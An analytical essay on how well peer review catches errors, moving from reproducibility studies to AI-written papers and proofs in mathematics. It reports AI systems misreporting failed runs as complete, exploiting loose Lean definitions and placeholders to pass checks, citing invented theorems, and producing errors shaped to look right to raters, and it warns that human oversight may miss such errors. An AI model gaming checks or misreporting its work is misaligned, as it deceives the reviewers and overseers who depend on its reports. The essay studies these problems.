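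The comparison was not a randomized experiment. At first the journal requested patient data when an editor was suspicious, and from 2019 it required the data from all authors in certain countries. Trials with spreadsheets may therefore have been worse to begin with. But selection could explain the whole difference only if the journal had obtained spreadsheets for nearly all of the false trials and almost none of the honest ones, and more than half of the trials with spreadsheets showed no false data. It seems much more likely that many trials without spreadsheets contained false data that Carlisle couldn't see.

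He judged the trials alone and knew which ones came with data, which weakens his verdicts. Some of the data he judged false might have had innocent explanations. But even if he was wrong about half of the 67, he would still have found false data in more than a fifth of the trials with spreadsheets.

Researchers who ask for a published paper's data often fail to obtain it. In 2011 *Science* began requiring its authors to share data and code on request. Stodden, Seiler and Ma (2018), in *An empirical analysis of journal policy effectiveness for computational reproducibility*, requested the data and code for 204 papers published under this rule. They obtained at least some of it for 44% of the papers and estimated that they could reproduce the results of 26%.

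Most of the other 74% of the papers failed because their materials were missing or incomplete, though people sometimes quote the 26% as if those papers were wrong. Stodden and her colleagues tried to reproduce 22 papers with adequate materials and succeeded with 21. The study therefore mainly shows how seldom anyone could check a paper in *Science*, and provides little evidence of how often a check would have found an error.

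SCORE shows the same pattern on a larger scale. The Center for Open Science reports that data were available for only 24% of 600 papers. Researchers tried to recompute the results of 143 papers and got approximately the same answer for 74% and exactly the same answer for 54%. They got approximately the same answer for 91% of the papers whose authors had shared both data and code, but for only 38% of those whose datasets the researchers had to rebuild from public sources such as a census. Some of the failures with rebuilt datasets must have been the researchers' own mistakes.

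Some journals have since adopted stricter policies. The Institute for Replication, a network that organizes teams to rerun published analyses, examined 110 economics and political science articles from 12 leading journals that require authors to share their data and code. Brodeur and colleagues (2026) report in *Reproducibility and Robustness of Economics and Political Science Research* that 85% were computationally reproducible. They call this perhaps an optimistic upper bound, since many journals have no such rule and the teams often chose which articles to check.

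*What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes a similar check of 64 articles from one of psychology's leading journals. Teams could fully reproduce 58.2% of the articles when they started from the final dataset, but only 28.4% when they started from the raw data. An error in deciding whom to exclude or in building a variable occurs before the final dataset exists, so a reviewer who received only that dataset could reproduce every number in the paper and still miss the error.

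Code that runs without problems can also be wrong. The institute's teams found coding errors in about a quarter of the 110 economics and political science articles. In the worst cases, authors had duplicated large numbers of observations, mislabelled the treatment for some or all observations, or used a different statistical model from the one the paper described. Many errors did not affect the conclusions. The true share of articles with errors is probably higher, because most packages did not include the raw data and the code that cleaned it.

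The teams also tried other reasonable ways to analyse the same data, such as dropping outliers or adding a control variable. Of the estimates that were originally significant, 72% stayed significant in the same direction. Only three articles lost all their significant results. In a similar exercise within SCORE, at least five analysts reanalysed each of 100 papers, and 74% of the analyses led to the same conclusion as the original. Such disagreements are often matters of judgement, so they should not all be counted as errors that the reviewers missed.

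SCORE found only weak relationships between its different measures of credibility. If visible errors caused most of the failed replications, papers whose numbers could be recomputed should replicate much more often than the rest. The weak relationships are consistent with chance producing false findings even when the calculations are correct. Reviewers who caught every miscalculation and coding error would make papers more accurate but might not raise the replication rate by much.

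Reviewers would also need far more time. Brodeur and colleagues report that their teams spent an average of 13 days on each article, whereas reviewers usually report spending only hours. More experienced teams also found that fewer results held up under other analyses. A reviewer with the data and code but only an afternoon to check them would probably find some of the errors, though nobody has tested how many.

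## Whether the record applies to work produced by AI

People wrote nearly all of the manuscripts behind the figures so far, and it isn't clear that they hold for manuscripts written by AI. Gusev and Bernal Neira, who cite the planted-error trials in favour of AI reviewers, accept that human reviewers have different blind spots from the system that wrote the paper and lose reputation if they pass bad work. But they think journals could get similar benefits by using a different developer's model as the reviewer and publishing its measured error rate.

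The same trials also support a warning about AI safety. Having people approve an advanced AI's work may not be enough to keep it in check, whoever the reviewers are, because they have to notice when the work is fatally wrong. Experts who report a third of the serious errors in a colleague's paper may report fewer in a paper by a system that is better than they are at making a bad argument look good. Whether AI errors are harder to see matters much more for this warning than for Gusev and Bernal Neira's argument, which is about who should review.

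### Why reviewers might miss more

Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers. An answer that only looks right to the rater earns the same reward as one that is right, so training can remove the errors that raters notice and leave those they don't. A paper by such a system could contain fewer errors than a human paper and still be harder to review, because a larger share of its errors would be plausible. Half of the *BMJ*'s reviewers found the biased randomization, but that rate would be a poor guide to how often reviewers catch plausible errors.

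Some evidence for this comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on unpublished research problems. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the systems tended to work through routine steps in meticulous detail and gloss over the hardest ones, sometimes by calling a key claim standard. In one solution, the system explained that (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1. A referee who reads a few passages of such a proof closely and trusts the rest would find most passages reassuring.

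Referees also rely on an author's record and on sudden changes in how much detail the author gives. An AI system may write just as fluently when it is wrong, and its account of whether it succeeded is unreliable. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a test on 97 scientific workflows. Under one common setup, three quarters of the failed runs still ended with a message that the work was complete. If a respected mathematician submits an AI-written proof under her name, the referee may trust it because of her record, even though she didn't write it.

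Human authors have usually looked for flaws in their own argument before submitting it. They can also answer a referee's questions or discover, as Wiles did, that they can't. Somebody who only wrote the prompt can pass a referee's question to the model but may not be able to judge the reply. Editors could require a person to vouch for every paper, but Gusev and Bernal Neira object that "from the outside a signature looks the same as a review".

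### Why they might miss fewer

Reviewers who know that AI wrote a paper may read it more suspiciously. That could lead them to report more errors, as Emerson's reviewers did when the paper reported that the treatment made no difference. But suspicious reviewers may also reject sound papers more often, in which case the journal gains less than the extra error reports suggest.

Journals can also ask for more supporting material from AI developers than from human authors. Many human authors never share their data, and some no longer have it. An AI agent works on a computer, so its developer can keep every prompt, program and intermediate result. Carlisle found false data far more often in trials that came with patients' data, so access to these records could matter more than the reviewer's skill. Developers don't always provide it, though. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced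 math* that OpenAI released proofs for hundreds of open problems in October 2026 but published the prompts for only ten.

For a mathematical proof, a journal can require formalization. A person then has to check only that the formal statement matches the theorem, which can be a small job. Leech and colleagues describe a 199-page proof about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, from OpenAI's release. Its formal statement takes nine lines and uses the standard library's definition of the function. They think this leaves little room for rigging the statement.

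Checking a formal statement is harder when it depends on new definitions, and AI systems exploit loose ones. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a group of AI agents that got 34 of 71 Lean tasks accepted through a shortcut in a definition. In another study, 44 proofs compiled, but an audit rejected 19 of them for using a placeholder that tells Lean to assume the result. A program can find the placeholder by listing a proof's assumptions, but it can't detect that a definition has the wrong meaning. In a formalization about the physics of gases, a human reviewer noticed that a theorem was true only because one class of objects in it contained nothing but the zero function.

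Lean also can't judge whether a result is new. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) lists novelty and significance among what a checked proof leaves open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the model had found existing papers that Thomas Bloom, who runs the database of these problems, hadn't known about. Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it. An outside expert corrected this mistake quickly, but the problems were famous and the claim was public.

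### What the First Proof referees found

The project's first round, in February 2026, was informal. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) shared ten questions from their own research and kept the answers encrypted while others tried to solve them. OpenAI published its attempts, and its chief scientist said, based on expert feedback, that at least six had a high chance of being correct. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that mathematicians soon found possible holes in at least one of the six. OpenAI later reassessed one attempt that it had thought likely correct, according to *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026).

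One mistake in six is too small a sample to estimate a false acceptance rate. How OpenAI chose which attempts to present may matter more. OpenAI's *first proof submissions* says that for some problems the company presented the best of a few attempts, as selected by human judgement. If all the attempts at a problem are wrong, this method selects the one that people find most convincing.

In the second round, in June, the organizers ran four AI systems themselves and recruited 30 expert referees, three for each problem. Two or three referees read each solution without knowing which system had produced it. A solution with errors needed only minor revisions if the referee was confident that a mathematician in the field could fix them and the referee wouldn't need to see the corrections. Solutions with worse errors needed major revisions or were rejected.

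The editors' decisions on the 39 solutions were as follows.

| Decision | Solutions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | 5 | 13% |
| Minor revisions | 12 | 31% |
| Major revisions | 3 | 8% |
| Reject | 19 | 49% |

Some of the rejected solutions were unlikely to have fooled anyone, since at least five were explicitly incomplete and others were attempts to prove something false. But several were wrong and confidently written. For a geometry problem set by the mathematician Larry Guth, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro offered a proof of a few lines that cited a theorem from one of Guth's earlier papers. The paper contains no such theorem. The invented one was essentially the result that the system had to prove, and all three referees noticed the error.

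The same system produced a purportedly complete proof for a problem about random processes. The proof cited a result that holds almost everywhere as if it held everywhere, and the whole difficulty of the problem lay in that difference. Abouzaid and colleagues write that a non-expert would find the error subtle, but all three referees rejected the solution.

Another system supported a crucial step with two citations, one of which covered only a special case while the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true, spent a long time looking for a proof, and debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions. In all, referees flagged a wrong, unsupportive or invented citation in at least 12 of the 39 solutions. Reviewers of medical papers seldom check references, and these referees may have caught the bad citations mainly because they knew the literature.

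These referees apparently did much better than the reviewers in the medical trials, although they spent less time on each solution than a mathematical referee usually spends on a paper. Each of the 39 solutions received two or three reports, and each referee wrote about three on average, mostly during a two-day meeting. But the conditions were unusually favourable. No solution could be longer than 12 pages, the organizers told referees to give correctness the greatest weight, and a referee could read several attempts at the same problem. The referees also compared the solutions with the human proof, which a journal's referee wouldn't have, and they knew that a machine had written the solutions.

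Nobody knows which errors the referees missed. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) took 16 of the solutions and used the referees' reports as the list of true errors, 24 in 13 flawed proofs. That list can't include an error that every referee overlooked. Formalizing the 17 solutions that passed would be a better test, because any found to have a serious gap would count as a false acceptance.

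The third round took place in October, again with 30 referees, and the organizers subtracted points for wrong answers to discourage guessing. First Proof (2026) reports that the best system, ProofCouncil, solved nine of the ten problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the other scores. MerLean solved four problems, and Humanize, which uses a freely downloadable model, solved none. Anthropic's entry, Siege, gave no answer to five problems and solved three of the other five.

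A referee's task therefore depends a great deal on which system the author used. In October, nine in ten of ProofCouncil's proofs were right, and none of Humanize's were. The better systems' proofs were not correspondingly easier to check. Only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, and a third of ProofCouncil's got negative average marks for clarity.

### AI-written papers outside mathematics

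There is less evidence from other fields, and it is mixed. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe case studies that Kirgis and colleagues published in July 2026. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 started from the same point as two human teams preparing papers for a machine learning conference. In six days it did a large amount of engineering and wrote up its results, but the human teams rejected both of its papers. The researchers repeated one of the two case studies with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found similar failures.

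The original authors were close to ideal reviewers, because they had worked on the same question and knew where it was difficult. A conference reviewer new to the problem might have accepted the papers, so the case studies are better evidence that those agents produced bad research than that peer review would have stopped it.

ScientistTwo, a Google system that also uses Claude Opus 4.8 for its coding and experiments, got a much better reception. It produced 86 papers from 107 research problems, and nine human reviewers who read 33 of them judged them on a par with accepted human-written papers. Google's own researchers reported this result, and they gave the system problems whose solutions a program could score, which makes false claims of success easier to catch. The reviewers may have judged the papers this way because they were as sound as human ones, or because their faults were as hard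 to see. To find out, someone would have to establish which papers were wrong.

Human reviewers can catch errors that automated checks miss. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a study in which people found fabricated or unsupported claims in AI-written manuscripts that had already passed automated review. How many such claims they missed is unknown.

### Proofs that nobody has read in full

Since September 2026, AI companies have announced proofs much longer than any in the First Proof tests. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow came with a version in Lean, which seemed to guarantee that the 166-page paper was correct. On 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean version doesn't match the proof in the paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve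 the problem, but by a different argument. OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs.

If Hansen is right, the theorem still holds, but the written proof is no longer guaranteed to be correct and needs a referee like any other. The discrepancy took four weeks to emerge, though the proof was one of the most closely watched in the world. A similar mismatch in an ordinary paper could easily go unnoticed.

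On the day Hansen's team published, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. The company claimed to have fully solved 63% of the problems and settled special cases of another 27%. Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, but four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

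Leech and colleagues regard repairs on that scale as normal for frontier research. Three withdrawals among 372 problems would be under 1%, but after four days this is only a minimum. Some results also depend on others in the same release. The proof that no algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions relies on two new results that nobody had confirmed, so an error in either could invalidate the proof.

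A later check of eleven other OpenAI preprints suggests that many more small errors remain. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI checking tool, found a nontrivial mistake in every one. OpenAI's internal review had missed these mistakes. Outside experts confirmed them, but the main conclusions survived. Bergman's reviews of human papers show a milder form of the same pattern, with more wrong proofs than wrong theorems.

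Some groups of experts have checked AI-produced proofs without refereeing them in the usual sense. In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically consistent. Five physicists spent about two weeks on it. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they checked whether the Lean version, which runs to around a million lines, corresponded to the problem, and said they were satisfied. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

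Computer scientists whom OpenAI had invited to examine another of its October results said in an open letter that taking part did not amount to certifying the result. A panel of mathematicians based at the Institute for Advanced Study had just advised against such invitations. According to *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*, from the Czech news site SMARTmania, the panel warned that companies that choose who sees a result first can use those people's reputations and bias the selection. An editor who let authors pick their own referees would run the same risk.

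The most extreme case so far is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced on 20 November. He found it with Claude and published it only as 17 million lines of Lean. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that by the next day independent mathematicians had confirmed every step with several different checking programs, which no referee could have done by reading. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that mathematicians disagree about the value of a proof that no person has read in full.

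The detection rates of human referees hardly matter for a proof that doesn't rely on people to check its steps. People still have to confirm that it proves the right statement. This is easier for the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians have stated precisely for more than a century, than for a theorem about objects that an AI system has just defined. The trials of peer review don't measure how well experts make this check.

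### When there are too many papers to read

Reviewers can't catch errors in papers they don't have time to review. Gusev and Bernal Neira ran groups of AI agents for a few weeks on subscriptions costing $800 a month. The agents produced enough material for 45 papers and eight proposed programmes of experiments. Checking all 53 at three working days each would take one person about 160 working days, or more than seven months. Gusev and Bernal Neira consider three days too short for a careful check.

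They found no major error in the part they had read, but the agents had already corrected some large ones. In one case, the agents claimed to have certified bounds for 269 of 289 test problems. In a later check, agents found that the certifying program accepted invalid steps, and the claim fell to 203 in the final draft. Human readers would have had to find this error by checking the program behind the results, which reviewers rarely do.

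By a similar estimate, refereeing the 722 manuscripts in OpenAI's release would take between 5,800 and 7,200 hours, or three to four years of one person's work, if each took the usual eight to ten hours. The profession could do this, since 722 referees would each need little more than a day. But the usual figure comes from ordinary papers, and some of these manuscripts are far longer. Few people can judge any particular one, and the same specialists would be asked to referee the next release too.

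A simple formula shows how a change in submissions can alter what journals publish. Let *p* be the share of submissions that are fatally flawed, *m* the false acceptance rate and *a* the acceptance rate of sound papers. The flawed share of accepted papers is then

pm / [pm + (1 − p)a].

Suppose a journal gets 1,000 submissions, of which 200 are fatally flawed, and accepts 30% of the flawed papers and 50% of the sound ones. It publishes 60 flawed papers and 400 sound ones, so 13% of what it publishes is flawed. If AI raises the number of flawed submissions to 500 out of 1,000, reviewers who are as good as before will accept 150 flawed papers and 250 sound ones, and the flawed share will rise to 37.5%. These inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for a real journal.

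| Situation | *p* | *m* | *a* | Flawed share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 13% |
| More flawed submissions | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 37.5% |
| More flawed submissions, with errors that are harder to see | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 55% |
| More flawed submissions, and reviewers who reject twice as readily | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 37.5% |
| More flawed submissions, and checks that catch most flaws | 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.5 | 13% |

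Suspicion alone doesn't help in this example. If reviewers accept half as many flawed and sound papers alike, the journal publishes half as many papers, but 37.5% of them are still flawed. The journal needs reviewers or checks that better distinguish flawed papers from sound ones. To get the flawed share back to 13%, it would have to cut its false acceptance rate from 30% to 7.5% without rejecting more sound papers. Requiring data, code or a formalized proof might achieve that in some fields, but a general warning to be careful probably wouldn't.

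The value of *p* for AI-written work varies widely. In First Proof's second round, 22 of the 39 solutions (56%) needed major revisions or deserved rejection, while in the third round ProofCouncil failed on one problem in ten. AI systems also screened 700 of Erdős's problems and flagged 212 possible solutions. People graded 200 of these and found 63 correct, so more than two thirds were wrong. These figures describe the systems' output, not journal submissions. An author who reads and tests the work before submitting it will discard many of the failures that a less careful author would send to a journal.

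Gusev and Bernal Neira suggest that AI should do much of the reviewing, and that experts should check a random sample of the work it accepts and publish the error rate. The sample could be fairly small. If 10% of the accepted papers were fatally flawed, experts who always recognized a fatal flaw would have a 96% chance of finding at least one flawed paper in a sample of 30. Finding none would therefore be good evidence that the share was below 10%.

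But experts don't always recognize a fatal flaw. If they missed the flaw in 30% of the flawed papers they read, finding none in a sample of 30 papers would rule out only a flawed share above about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the errors were plausible enough that they missed 60%, that threshold would rise to about 24%. An audit would therefore also have to measure how often the auditors miss flaws, for example by mixing in papers with planted errors.
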